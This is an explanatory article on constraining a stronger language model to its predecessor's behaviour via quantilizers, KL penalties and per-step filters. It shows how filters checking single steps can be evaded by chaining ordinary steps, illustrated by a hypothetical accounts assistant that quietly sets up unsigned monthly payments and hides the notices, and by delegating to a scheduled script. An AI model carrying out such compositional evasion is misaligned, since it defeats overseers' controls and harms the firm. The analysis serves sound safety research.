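# Holding a capable model to its predecessor's behaviour when likely steps add up to unlikely plans

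## What it means to limit a model to what its predecessor would do

Limiting a model to its predecessor's behaviour is a proposal for making capable AI systems safer. A developer runs a new language model (the successor) alongside an older, weaker one (the predecessor), and lets the successor act only in ways the predecessor might plausibly have acted. Both models produce text, and both can work as agents, meaning that a computer carries out some of their text as commands, such as sending an email, querying a database or running a script.

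The reason for the proposal is that developers have more evidence about the predecessor than about its successor. By the time a successor is ready, people have used the predecessor for months, some of them have tried hard to misuse it, and its developer has a fair idea of how it goes wrong. The successor has only test results, which cover the situations that somebody thought of. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes the general idea as keeping an agent close to a more familiar "base policy", where a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to the next action given everything so far. The base policy need only avoid the particular outcomes one is worried about, so a predecessor that invents citations could still serve as a limit against theft.

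A post on the forum LessWrong, *to limit impact limit kl divergence*, comes closest to the predecessor version. It treats a model like GPT-4 as the known quantity, runs a stronger model of unknown safety alongside it, and mixes the two models' probabilities for each piece of text, with a cap on how far the mixture can lean towards the stronger model. Its author was not very reassured by the result, because the bound on catastrophe was too weak to guarantee that security measures adequate for the old model would also be adequate for the mixture.

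A stronger model can be useful even when it is limited to what its weaker predecessor might do, because the predecessor does the right thing some of the time. If the predecessor would find a good solution in one attempt out of twenty, a successor that picks that solution every time is far more useful, and it still does only what the predecessor might have done. The proposal depends on how much there is to gain by choosing well among things the predecessor might do, and on whether the limit really confines the successor to those things.

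### Probabilities of steps and of trajectories

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token; the software draws one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, write it for a model $\rho$ and tokens $x_0$ to $x_{n-1}$ as

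$$\rho(x_0 \cdots x_{n-1}) = \prod_{0 \le k < n} \rho(x_k \mid x_0 \cdots x_{k-1}).$$

An agent also interacts with an environment. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes this interaction as a loop. The history contains the task and all observations and actions so far. The agent samples an action given that history, the environment returns an observation, and both are added to the history. The full record of one run is called a trajectory.

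Suppose an office assistant has to find out why a report is late. Given what has happened so far at each step, the predecessor assigns probability 0.5 to opening the shared calendar, then 0.2 to searching the mailbox for the report's name, then 0.1 to writing to the colleague responsible. The product is 0.01, so if the calendar and the mailbox return the same contents each time, the predecessor takes exactly this route in one run out of a hundred. The trajectory's full probability also includes the chance of each observation, but that chance does not depend on which model acted, so it cancels when we compare two models on the same trajectory.

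Products of many small numbers are awkward, so the field works with logarithms. The *surprisal* of an event is minus the natural logarithm of its probability, measured in nats. The three steps above have surprisals of about 0.7, 1.6 and 2.3 nats. Multiplying probabilities corresponds to adding surprisals, so the whole route has a surprisal of about 4.6 nats.

Unlike surprisal, the *log-likelihood ratio* compares two models. It is the logarithm of how many times more probable a trajectory is under the successor than under the predecessor. If the successor gives the same three steps probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, their product is 0.24, which is 24 times the predecessor's 0.01, and the log-likelihood ratio is about 3.2 nats. A step can have low surprisal under the predecessor and still raise the ratio, because the successor may nearly always take a step that the predecessor often takes.

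*KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler) is the average log-likelihood ratio when the successor acts. Suppose the predecessor picks option A with probability 0.9 and option B with probability 0.1, while the successor picks each half the time. When the successor picks A, the log ratio is $\ln(0.5/0.9)$, about −0.59; when it picks B, the log ratio is $\ln(0.5/0.1)$, about 1.61. The average is 0.51 nats. Cohen and colleagues interpret this as the evidence in favour of the successor that an onlooker, unsure which model was acting, could expect to gather. The divergence is infinite if the successor ever does something to which the predecessor gives probability zero.

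### Quantilizers, and the guarantee for a single choice

The proposal has two precursors, of which the quantilizer is the more explicitly concerned with safety. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it as an alternative to systems that pick whatever scores highest. The concern was that a score never captures everything its designers care about, and that the highest-scoring option often exploits what is missing. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution over actions, ranks them by score, and samples at random from the top fraction $1/N$ of that distribution. For the trusted distribution, MIRI's *New paper* (2015) suggests a set of actions weighted by how likely a human is to perform them.

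Suppose a trusted source would propose any of 1,000 ways to cut a department's costs, all equally likely. One would do €1 million of damage and the rest would do none, so picking at random has an expected harm of €1,000. The harmful option also shows the largest savings on paper, so a system that maximises those savings is certain to pick it and do €1 million of harm. A quantilizer with $N = 20$ picks at random from the 50 options with the largest savings on paper. It has a 1 in 50 chance of picking the harmful one, so the expected harm is €20,000, which is 20 times the expected harm of picking from all 1,000.

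That factor of 20 holds in general. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the property behind it: no action becomes more than $N$ times as probable as it was under the trusted distribution $D$. Writing $Q$ for the quantilizer and $c(a)$ for the harm of action $a$, which may be zero but never negative,

$$Q(a) \le N \cdot D(a) \ \text{ for every } a, \quad \text{hence} \quad \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; N \sum_a D(a)\,c(a).$$

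A quantilizer's expected harm is at most $N$ times that of the trusted distribution, even if nobody knows what the harm is. Taylor also proved that no other method of choosing can score higher while keeping this bound for every possible harm. The bound applies to a single choice and fails when a quantilizer makes many choices in a row.

The guarantee also depends on its assumptions. Carey shows that it no longer holds when the score can err without limit in both directions, missing benefits as well as harms. He then tested quantilizers on three simulated control tasks with deliberately misleading scores. In one, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, although the designer wanted it to travel and stay up. Agents trained to maximise the score gamed it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers beat them. But the quantilizers substantially outperformed plain imitation of the human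 demonstrations only in the hopping task, and only at the most selective setting ($N = 100$). In the other two tasks they did somewhat worse than imitation. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only task to which the guarantee applied.

Language models made the trusted distribution easy to obtain, because a model trained to predict human text is already a distribution over things people might write. One can draw $N$ answers from it and keep the one that scores best. This is not exactly a quantilizer, but it also caps how much more likely any answer can become. Each answer has $N$ chances to be drawn, so it becomes at most $N$ times as likely as before. Using the predecessor as the trusted distribution comes close to the predecessor limit.

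### The KL penalty in training

The other ancestor is a routine part of how developers train language models by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model produces answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards answers that earn more. Ziegler and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 this way in 2019, with a reward that a second model had learned from human comparisons. Such a learned reward has errors, and as the textbook treatment in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the concern, a policy that maximises it may exploit them. So Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a penalty for drifting from the original model $\rho$:

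$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $r$ the learned reward and $\pi$ the model in training. The logarithm is the log-likelihood ratio from above. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer that has become 24 times as probable loses about 0.32 points of reward. Averaged over the model's own answers, the penalty is $\beta$ times the KL divergence.

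Ziegler and colleagues used the term to keep the model in the region where the learned reward is still valid, to preserve variety, and, in their style-writing tasks, to keep the text coherent and on topic. In some runs they adjusted $\beta$ automatically to hold the divergence at a target, in one case 8 nats. A model would reach 8 nats if it always gave an answer that the original model would have given once in about 3,000 attempts. When they allowed more divergence, reward rose and the samples became less natural. Cohen and colleagues name ChatGPT as the most prominent descendant of this method.

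A training penalty is not a strict limit, though. A large enough reward can outweigh the penalty for any deviation to which the original model gives some probability, and nobody compares the two models after training ends. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post objected to the logarithm, because an action with a one-in-a-trillion chance under the safe model adds only about 28 nats to the penalty. The reader suggested filtering each step instead, so that the unknown model could choose only among the safe model's most likely actions, those that together make up 98% of its probability.

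### The step filter

A step filter runs while the successor is working, and it goes like this:

1. The successor proposes a step, given the history so far.
2. The predecessor reads the same history and computes the probability it would have given to that step.
3. If the probability reaches a threshold, the step goes ahead.
4. If not, the successor proposes another. After a set number of failures the system falls back on a step drawn from the predecessor itself.

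The 98% rule works well when the predecessor clearly favours one option. But if the predecessor spreads its probability evenly over a hundred options, 98 of them pass, very likely including a harmful one with a 1% chance. Researchers in batch reinforcement learning, where a program learns from a fixed log of somebody else's decisions, settled on a relative threshold. In *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), the learner may take an action only if its probability under a model of the old behaviour, divided by that of the likeliest action, exceeds some $\tau$. Suppose the old behaviour gives four actions probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02. With $\tau = 0.1$, the cutoff is 0.06, and the learner takes whichever of the top three it values most. Raising $\tau$ from 0 to 1 moves the learner from free optimisation to pure imitation.

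*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019) brought this idea closer to language models by using a strong pre-trained model as the old behaviour that limits what a dialogue agent may choose. The fallback in the fourth step has a precedent in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017), where a new policy reverts to the existing one wherever uncertainty is too high. In *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019), Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes showed that guarantees of safe improvement still hold when the old policy has to be estimated from data.

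These researchers distrusted actions outside the log because they had no data on how such actions turn out. Their problem was simpler than the one in AI safety, because they did not assume that the learner would search for ways around the limit. They also knew that the limit had a drawback, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out: if the old policy never takes the best action in some state, the new one cannot discover it, however much data it has.

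The filter still has considerable advantages. Scoring a step that is already written takes one pass through the predecessor, which is usually the smaller model, and the check happens before an email is sent or a script runs. The filter needs only the history and the next step, so nobody has to define harm, guess at the successor's aims or wait to see where a sequence of steps is heading. It keeps no running total of how unusual the earlier steps were.

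### What counts as a step

"Step" could mean a token, a tool call (one complete command to a piece of software) or a full turn, including any reasoning the model writes before it acts. The filter receives different input in each case.

A tool call of 20 tokens, each with probability 0.7 under the predecessor, passes a token filter with a threshold of 0.01. The call as a whole has probability $0.7^{20}$, about 0.0008, so a filter on whole calls with the same threshold rejects it, even though it is an ordinary command that could be phrased in many ways. Averaging the surprisal over tokens avoids this problem but can hide a single unlikely token. The ordinary call averages 0.36 nats per token. A call in which 19 tokens have probability 0.95 and one, inside the recipient's address, has probability 0.001 averages 0.39 nats, almost the same, although the token filter would reject it.

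A filter that scores only the successor's command misses anything unusual in the reasoning that led to it. Once the successor has written two paragraphs concluding that the file should go to a certain address, the predecessor may give the resulting command a very high probability because those paragraphs are now part of the history. Researchers measuring how unusual an action is must also choose whether to include the reasoning. Zhu and colleagues compute an action's surprisal from the action's tokens, but their log-likelihood ratio covers the complete response in each turn, including the reasoning.

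### Five ordinary steps

In a hypothetical firm, the accounts office uses the successor as an assistant. A step filter with sensible thresholds checks the assistant's tool calls. One Monday the assistant adds a new supplier to the register. On Tuesday it raises a €4,800 purchase order for consulting work. Orders under €5,000 need one signature, which the assistant may give. On Wednesday it sets up a mail rule that files payment notices in a folder, because the inbox is crowded. On Thursday it adds the invoice to the weekly payment run. On Friday it makes the order monthly.

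Clerks in that office routinely take each of these five steps, and so did the predecessor when it had the job, so the filter passes them all. Together, the steps send money every month to a company nobody there has heard of, with no second signature and no notice that anyone will read. No one in the office would have done that, and nothing in the predecessor's record suggests that it would have either. Can any threshold on single steps stop this plan and still let the office pay its suppliers, or do the five steps have to be assessed together?

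## The probability argument from likely steps to an unlikely plan

No threshold on single steps can stop the accounts-office plan and still let the office pay its suppliers. The reason is easiest to see in a made-up task that is simple enough to calculate in full.

Suppose a task takes 20 steps. At each one, the predecessor takes option A with probability 0.9 and option B with probability 0.1, whatever it did before. The step filter allows any option that the predecessor takes with probability above 0.05, so a successor that always takes B passes all 20 checks. The predecessor would produce the same run with probability $0.1^{20}$, or $10^{-20}$. At a thousand runs a second, it would need about three billion years to produce one. A plan like this, which the predecessor would almost never produce although each step passes the filter, is a *compositional escape*.

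Surprisal shows how far the plan is from the predecessor's ordinary behaviour. Each A has a surprisal of 0.11 nats and each B has 2.30. The predecessor takes B about twice per run, so its runs average 6.5 nats, with a standard deviation of 2.9. The all-B plan totals 46.1 nats, more than 13 standard deviations above that average. Adding up the surprisals would reveal the plan, but the step filter checks each of the twenty steps separately and allows a surprisal of 2.30 nats every time.

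Moving the threshold doesn't help. If it is below 0.1, the filter allows a run of twenty Bs as readily as a single B. If it is above 0.1, the filter bans B altogether, which rules out the 88% of the predecessor's own runs that contain at least one B and leaves the successor with no choices to make. The same problem arises in the accounts office, where clerks sometimes set up mail rules and add suppliers, so a filter that blocks those steps also blocks ordinary work.

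Adding up the surprisals catches the all-B plan because that plan is so extreme. A more realistic plan might need B at only five particular steps, with A at the other 15. Its total of 13.1 nats is high, but the predecessor takes B five times or more in about 4% of its runs, so totals like this occur regularly. Yet the chance that the predecessor takes B at those five particular steps is one in 100,000. If the assistant's five steps come during a busy week of invoices, their combined surprisal may look normal.

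### Fifty even choices

In some tasks, the total surprisal carries no information. Suppose a task has 50 steps, and the predecessor is equally likely to choose either of two options at each one. Every possible plan then has the same probability, $2^{-50}$, or about one in a million billion. Every plan also has the same surprisal, 34.7 nats, so the standard deviation is zero.

Now suppose that only one of those plans is useful. For example, 50 switches might open a lock in only one combination. The successor knows the combination and sets the switches correctly every time. Under the predecessor, that combination is as likely as any other, so a whole-plan filter that relies on this probability alone cannot distinguish the successor's plan from the predecessor's random flipping at any threshold.

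KL divergence does pick up the difference, because it also takes account of how probable the plan is under the successor. The successor gives this plan probability 1 and the predecessor gives it $2^{-50}$, so

$$\ln \frac{1}{2^{-50}} = 50 \ln 2 \approx 34.7 \text{ nats}.$$

If the successor also flipped the switches at random, the divergence would be zero, although any single run would have the same surprisal as before. An observer without access to the successor's probabilities could test whether it was choosing at random by running the task again. The predecessor would repeat its previous plan on average once in $2^{50}$ attempts, while the successor repeats its plan every time. But in real use, exactly the same task seldom recurs.

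Every long ordinary run has a low joint probability, so a low joint probability does not show that a successor has escaped. An escape also need not have a lower joint probability than ordinary runs have. "A plan the predecessor would almost never produce" therefore has to refer to a group of plans with the same relevant result, and to how often the predecessor produces any member of that group. If it referred to one exact sequence, every run of the 50-switch task would count as an escape. If a million of the combinations opened the lock and the successor chose evenly among them, the divergence would fall to 20.8 nats. In the accounts office, the group contains every way of paying an unknown company without a second signature or a notice that anyone reads.

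A large KL divergence does not by itself mean that something is wrong either. A customer would want the lock opened every time, and the divergence would be the same 34.7 nats if the combination opened a neighbour's safe instead.

Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) explains why a system that always chooses the same option is hard to make safe. It loses the quantilizer's cap, and in the worst case, that option could carry all of the hidden harm. Carey adds that subtracting a penalty for improbability from the score does not solve this, because the system still tends to settle on one option. In the lock example, every plan gets the same penalty, so the penalty does not change which plan ranks highest.

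### Taking the best tenth, twenty times

The quantilizer's guarantee covers only a single choice. MIRI reported in 2015 that Taylor had found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and the 20-step task illustrates how poorly they can behave.

Suppose B scores higher than A at every step. B makes up exactly a tenth of the predecessor's probability, so a quantilizer that samples from the best tenth takes B. It does so 20 times in a row. Each time, B becomes 10 times as probable as it was under the predecessor, which is the most that a setting of $N = 10$ allows. Write $Q$ for the quantilizer, $D$ for the predecessor, $a_t$ for the step taken at time $t$ and $h_t$ for the history before it. For a plan of $T$ steps, the factors multiply:

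$$\frac{Q(a_1,\dots,a_T)}{D(a_1,\dots,a_T)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{Q(a_t \mid h_t)}{D(a_t \mid h_t)} \;\le\; N^T.$$

With $N = 10$ and $T = 20$, a plan can become up to $10^{20}$ times as probable, and the all-B plan reaches this limit. A quantilizer that chose once among whole plans would rank complete runs by their number of Bs and sample from the best tenth, so no plan could become more than 10 times as probable.

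Choosing 100 actions in a row at the 99th percentile is not the same as choosing a policy at the 99th percentile, according to a LessWrong answer to a question about quantilizers. The trusted source would match or beat any one of those actions once in a hundred tries, but it would need about $10^{200}$ tries to match or beat all of them in a single run.

Suppose something goes badly wrong whenever the first six steps are all B. Under the predecessor this happens with probability $10^{-6}$. A whole-plan quantilizer with $N = 10$ can raise that to $10^{-5}$ at most. For the step-by-step quantilizer, the formula gives a limit of $10^{20} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{14}$, which is useless as a limit on a probability. This quantilizer always takes B, so six steps are enough to raise the probability of harm from $10^{-6}$ to 1.

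One could try to fix the step-by-step version by making each choice much less selective. To keep the product over 20 steps at 10, each step can multiply a probability by at most $10^{1/20}$, about 1.12. The quantilizer then discards only the worst 11% of the options at each step. The table compares the four ways of choosing.

| How the system chooses | Most that any plan's probability can grow | Average number of Bs in 20 steps | Probability of the harm |
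|---|---|---|---|
| As the predecessor does | 1 times | 2.0 | $10^{-6}$ |
| Best tenth of whole plans | 10 times | 4.6 | $10^{-5}$ |
| Best tenth at every step | $10^{20}$ times | 20 | 1 |
| Best 89% at every step | 10 times | 2.2 | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ |

If more Bs mean better work, the method in the last row improves on the predecessor much less than the whole-plan quantilizer does under the same cap, gaining 0.2 Bs rather than 2.6. When the cap is divided evenly among the steps, it has to allow for a system that departs from the predecessor as far as it can at every step. A choice among whole plans can favour runs with many Bs, wherever those Bs fall. There are theorems on how such limits grow with the length of a sequence.

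In one important case, repeating the choice does not weaken the limit on each step. This is when the total harm is a sum of separate harms, each depending on only one step. If every B costs €100, the predecessor's expected cost is €200 and the all-B plan costs €2,000, which is 10 times as much, even though the plan has become $10^{20}$ times as probable. The expected harm from each step grows by at most a factor of $N$, so the expected total does too.

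Nobody can be sure in advance that harms will add up in this way, because the harm can lie entirely in the combination of steps. In a thought experiment from the early discussion of quantilizers, a program buys or sells one share every minute, where the trusted trader would do either with probability 0.5. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the resulting file as software. The program could spell out the code of a hostile AI through its trades. No trade is more than twice as probable as it was with the trader, so anyone who assumed that harms add up would conclude that the program is at most twice as dangerous. The set-up is far-fetched, and its inventor thought that independent quantilizing would not lead to this outcome and would usually be safe.

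### Selection and drift

In the 20-step task, the predecessor's probabilities never change, so B is as unusual at step 20 as at step 1. The danger comes entirely from selection, because the successor leans the same way at every step and the small factors multiply. Real language models also drift, because the predecessor's probabilities for the next step depend on the history. After enough unusual steps, the predecessor would never have reached that history by itself, and its probabilities there are little help in judging what is safe.

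The predecessor's record covers the situations it usually got into, so it doesn't support relying on a high probability in an unfamiliar one. The predecessor might rightly give a probability of 0.9 to approving a routine payment when someone else has checked the supplier, but it may give much the same probability when the successor had added the supplier itself.

Drift can also make an unusual plan look more normal as it goes on, because language models tend to continue patterns in their input. Suppose the predecessor raises B's probability from 0.1 to 0.5 after five Bs in a row. The first five Bs still have a surprisal of 2.30 nats each, but the next 15 have only 0.69 each, so the total for the all-B plan falls from 46.1 nats to 21.9. A suspicious history may instead lead the predecessor to give a low probability to everything except stopping to ask, and then the step filter works better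 than the simple calculation suggests.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, trained a program to dose insulin in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, using a score that put too much weight on the cost of the insulin. One resulting policy stayed close to the trusted policy in the doses it gave, and was only more likely to give slightly less. But the patients' typical glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range. A slightly small dose is harmless when the patient's glucose is normal, but not when many earlier doses were slightly small too.

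They then compared two kinds of training penalty. One kept the program's choice of action in each state close to the trusted policy's. The other limited the difference in how often the two policies visited each state, or took each action there. They scored the results by the patients' health, in thousands, with scores closer to zero being better. The trusted policy scored −72.6. The best penalty on actions scored −73.4, which was no improvement, and the best penalty on visits scored −47.6. Training directly on patients' health, which was possible only because the researchers had the simulator, scored −43.4. Penalties on visits also did better in simulations of traffic and of a pandemic and in a small grid world, though one version that counted states and ignored actions did badly in traffic.

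Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no penalty on the choice of actions can guarantee that a policy improves on the trusted one by the true standard. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for chatbots trained on single answers, because each episode ends after one action. The researchers expected the difference to matter once developers trained language models over many turns or with tools, which developers now do.

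Limiting visits also has problems. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests the idea in four small grid worlds, each with three policies: a safe one, one that exploits a flawed score, and one trained on the true goal. For each of ten training runs per world, it checks whether any strength of penalty would rank the policy trained on the true goal above the other two. The penalty has to be weak enough that the real improvement is worth its distance from the safe policy, and strong enough to rank the exploit below that improvement. In many cases no such strength exists. If a real improvement is as far from the safe policy as a higher-scoring exploit is, a penalty on distance cannot rank the improvement above the exploit.

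A count of visits also depends on what the designers include in the state. If the state covers the supplier register, the mail rules and the payment schedule together, then by Friday the accounts office is in a state that the predecessor would hardly ever have brought about. If it covers only the form open on the screen, the model visits only states that were routine for the predecessor.

Selection and drift are different, but drift usually needs some selection to start. If no plan may become more than 10 times as probable as it was under the predecessor, a situation that the predecessor reaches once in a million runs has a probability of at most one in 100,000. A cap on whole plans therefore also limits drift. Without such a cap, very little selection at each step can be enough to start it. Selection of 0.01 nats per dose is almost undetectable in a single dose, but it adds up to 10 nats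 over a thousand doses.

### What an escape requires

This happens only if the filter leaves some slack, meaning that it admits more than one option at enough steps. In the 20-step task, there is slack because the threshold is 0.05 and an option with probability 0.1 passes it. A relative threshold of $\tau = 1$, which admits only the predecessor's most likely option, would leave no slack, but the successor would then be of no use. Any filter that allows the successor to be better than the predecessor leaves some slack. Filters differ in how much slack they leave and at how many steps.

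Slack alone is not very dangerous. A successor that picked at random between the two admissible options would take B every time in about one run in a million. To carry out the plan reliably, it needs the foresight to choose steps for what they make possible later. If B brings no benefit until the twentieth step, a system that judges each step by its immediate result has no reason to take it. Zhu and colleagues found something similar in agents trained by reinforcement learning. The agents' individual actions stay plausible under the base model, and their advantage lies in completing long tasks and recovering from errors.

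A model can have foresight in this sense without intending to get round the filter, or even planning explicitly. A developer who trains with the filter on and rewards only final results will reinforce whatever sequences of admissible steps lead to those results. These may include sequences that the predecessor would never have put together. The accounting assistant could have learned that money moves fastest when orders stay under €5,000 and nobody has to read the notices.

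The order and combination of steps in the task must also matter. If the only effect of each B is to cost €100, the step-by-step limit works as intended. In the accounts office, by contrast, the mail rule and the purchase order are each harmless on their own. Order matters there too, because if the assistant sets up the mail rule after the first payment notice has arrived, somebody may read the notice and ask about it. Agents that write software or handle money work on tasks like this all the time, because most useful work in these fields consists of steps that are worth little separately.

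### What step filters still stop

The argument so far limits what step filters can guarantee, but they still block any plan that requires a plainly atypical step. If the 20-step plan needs an option C, to which the predecessor gives a probability of 0.001, the filter stops the plan there, however cleverly the successor has chosen the other 19 steps. Many serious harms seem to need a step like that, such as sending the whole customer database to an outside address or switching off the logs.

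The successor may, though, be able to replace one atypical step with several ordinary ones. In its account of quantilizers, MIRI discusses a common worry that cautious systems might build or start a program that maximises the score without restraint, and hand the job to it. MIRI replied that a quantilizer will avoid this if such delegation is bizarre under its trusted distribution. That works when delegation is a single option with a low probability. But an agent that writes a short script on one day, gives it access to the data on another and schedules it to run every night may never take a step that looks bizarre. The longer plan does, however, take the successor more time and give people more chances to notice it.

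The step filter also works better on short tasks. With a threshold of 0.05, any three-step plan that passes has a probability of at least one in 8,000 under the predecessor, but a 20-step plan can pass with a probability of about $10^{-26}$. A step filter is therefore fairly close to a filter on the whole plan for an assistant that looks up a record, edits one field and reports back, but not for an agent that works unattended overnight.

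Anyone who wants an AI system to do something unusual, such as curing cancer, wants it to go beyond ordinary human plans, so a strict limit on whole plans would defeat the purpose. The LessWrong answer that warned against chaining percentiles suggests that some moderation in each action may still bring other benefits that nobody understands well yet. This is only a hope, but it fits how people often deal with one another. We trust a colleague with a novel project partly because the colleague doesn't lie, threaten or break into things along the way, even when the plan as a whole is new to us.

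The experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues give the hope some support. When they trained the insulin program on its flawed score with no penalty, it scored −599 by the true standard. The best penalty on actions brought that to −73.4, almost level with the trusted policy. In the traffic simulation, the program trained without a penalty scored −57.4 (again in thousands) and the trusted policy scored −2.28, while the best penalty on actions reached −1.29, better than both. Limits on single actions therefore prevented nearly all of the damage in these two simulations, although there is no general guarantee that they will. However, these penalties were applied during training, whereas a filter would be applied to a finished model. The researchers also reported each penalty at its best strength, which they found by checking the results against the true objective, and a developer who could do that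 would have little need for the limit.

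## Mathematical results on limits set per step and per sequence

Most theorems about step limits come from research on keeping an updated model close to the version that generated its training data. During reinforcement learning, one copy of a language model writes answers and another copy learns from them. The two copies gradually diverge, which can make training unstable. This research aims for stable training rather than safety, but the same mathematics applies because it also involves two models, a limit on how much they may differ at each step, and a long sequence over which small differences add up. The copy that wrote the data corresponds to the predecessor, and the updated copy to the successor.

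The differences often have mundane causes, and Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe three in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*. Fast text-generation software rounds numbers differently from training software. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, a rounding error can switch a token to a different sub-network, and the token's probability may then fall from 0.9 to about 0.001. Finally, the copy of the model that writes the answers is often several updates behind the copy being trained.

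### How small differences add up

The *KL chain rule* relates the divergence at single steps to the divergence of a whole text. Let $\pi$ be the successor, $\rho$ the predecessor and $h_t$ the text before token $x_t$. A text's log-likelihood ratio is the sum of its tokens' log ratios:

$$\ln\frac{\pi(x_1 \cdots x_T)}{\rho(x_1 \cdots x_T)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln\frac{\pi(x_t \mid h_t)}{\rho(x_t \mid h_t)}.$$

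Now average both sides over the texts that the successor writes. The left side becomes the KL divergence of the whole sequence. On the right, each term depends only on the text up to $x_t$, so whatever comes later has no effect on its average. For a given history, averaging over the next token gives the KL divergence at that step, $d(h_t)$. Hence

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \rho) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{h_t \sim \pi}\big[d(h_t)\big] \le T\delta$$

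if no step's divergence exceeds $\delta$. *Trust-Region Behavior Blending for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) contains the same derivation. Li and colleagues average over the older copy's texts instead, because those are the ones that trainers have, and the rule keeps its form.

With a limit of 0.0001 nats per token, the KL divergence between the two models can therefore reach 0.41 nats over a text of 4,096 tokens and 20 nats over an agent's run of 200,000 tokens. By Pinsker's inequality, the two models' probabilities for any event can differ by at most the square root of half this total. That bound is 0.45 at 4,096 tokens. At 20,000 tokens it reaches 1 and has no effect, because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

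Most trainers limit probability ratios, usually by *clipping*, in which a token stops contributing to an update once its probability has moved too far in the direction the update favours. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) proves that if clipping does keep every ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, the total divergence is at most a constant times the average length of the answers. For $\varepsilon = 0.2$ the constant is about 0.22 nats per token, which allows 914 nats over 4,096 tokens. Small updates stay far below this bound.

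*InterQ-RL* (Hao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in agents that work over many turns. It compared a full-precision model with a copy run at reduced numerical precision on 18,683 actions. An action often had nearly the same probability under both copies even when the history leading up to it did not, and the gap widened as the interaction went on.

### Why the classical guarantee fails on long texts

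A trainer wants to know whether an update will raise the model's average reward, but has only the older copy's answers. The usual estimate reweights each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. It ignores that the updated model might produce the preceding text more or less often than the older copy did. The estimate is therefore slightly wrong, and guaranteeing an improvement requires a bound on the error.

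Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest difference between the two models' probabilities for any event at a single step. By position $t$, the histories may have drifted apart by $(t-1)\varepsilon$. The classical argument multiplies this drift by the largest effect that one step can have and adds up the results:

$$|\text{error}| \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} 4\varepsilon \cdot (t-1)\varepsilon \;=\; 2T(T-1)\varepsilon^2 \;\le\; T(T-1)\,\delta.$$

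With $\delta = 0.0001$, the bound is 0.99 for 100 tokens and, as Li and colleagues calculate, 1,677 for 4,096 tokens. The second bound is useless because the reward in their setting lies between 0 and 1, so no update can change the average reward by more than 1.

They then prove several tighter bounds. One, called Pinsker-Marginal, uses the fact that KL divergence adds up while differences in probability grow only with its square root. The Mixed bounds replace the growing drift with a single figure for the whole sequence.

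| Bound | Growth with length $T$ | Value at 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | $T^2$ | 1,677 |
| Pinsker-Marginal | $T^{3/2}$ | 35.0 |
| Mixed, using KL divergence | $T$ | 8.2 |
| Mixed, using differences in probability | $T$ | 4.1 |

Li and colleagues describe their guarantee as non-vacuous, but even 8.2 and 4.1 exceed the largest possible change in reward. With the other settings fixed, these two Mixed bounds would fall to 1 only if the sequences were shortened to about 500 and 1,000 tokens, respectively. Both bounds also depend on more than a step limit. The 8.2 figure assumes that the whole sequence diverges by only 0.01 nats, about a fortieth of what the per-token limit would allow. The best results therefore come from limiting both the steps and the sequence.

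All of these bounds concern an estimate of reward. A developer who wanted to limit a model's behaviour could directly use the drift in the histories, which is at most 0.45 at these settings. This is a real limit but a weak one for safety, because it would still allow the probability of a harm to rise from one in a million to several per cent.

### A small total can hide a large step

A cap on the sequence total cannot replace the step limit either. Li and colleagues prove that no formula can turn a cap on the total into a cap on the worst step. Suppose two models are identical except in one situation, where they diverge by 1 nat, and this situation comes up in one run out of 10,000. The divergence of the whole sequence is 1 nat times 1/10,000, or 0.0001 nats. As the situation becomes rarer, the total shrinks towards zero while the worst step stays at 1 nat.

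In the accounts office, this could be an assistant that behaves like its predecessor except on the rare day when both managers are away. Its KL divergence from the predecessor is tiny because it is averaged over all days. Adding up the log-likelihood ratios from that one day would give a better chance of noticing the difference, because that total isn't averaged with ordinary days.

A developer who needs to limit both the worst step and the whole sequence therefore has to impose two limits.

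### Discarding whole sequences

Li and colleagues' remedy, Trust Region Masking, works on complete answers:

1. The older copy writes an answer, and the system stores the probabilities it gave to every possible token at each position.
2. The updated copy reads the same answer and computes its own probabilities.
3. The system calculates the KL divergence at each position and takes the largest value.
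4. If that value exceeds the threshold, the trainer learns nothing from the answer.

They argue that ignoring only the offending token would not help, because the two models would still differ just as much and the rest of the answer would still follow from a history that the updated model might not have produced.

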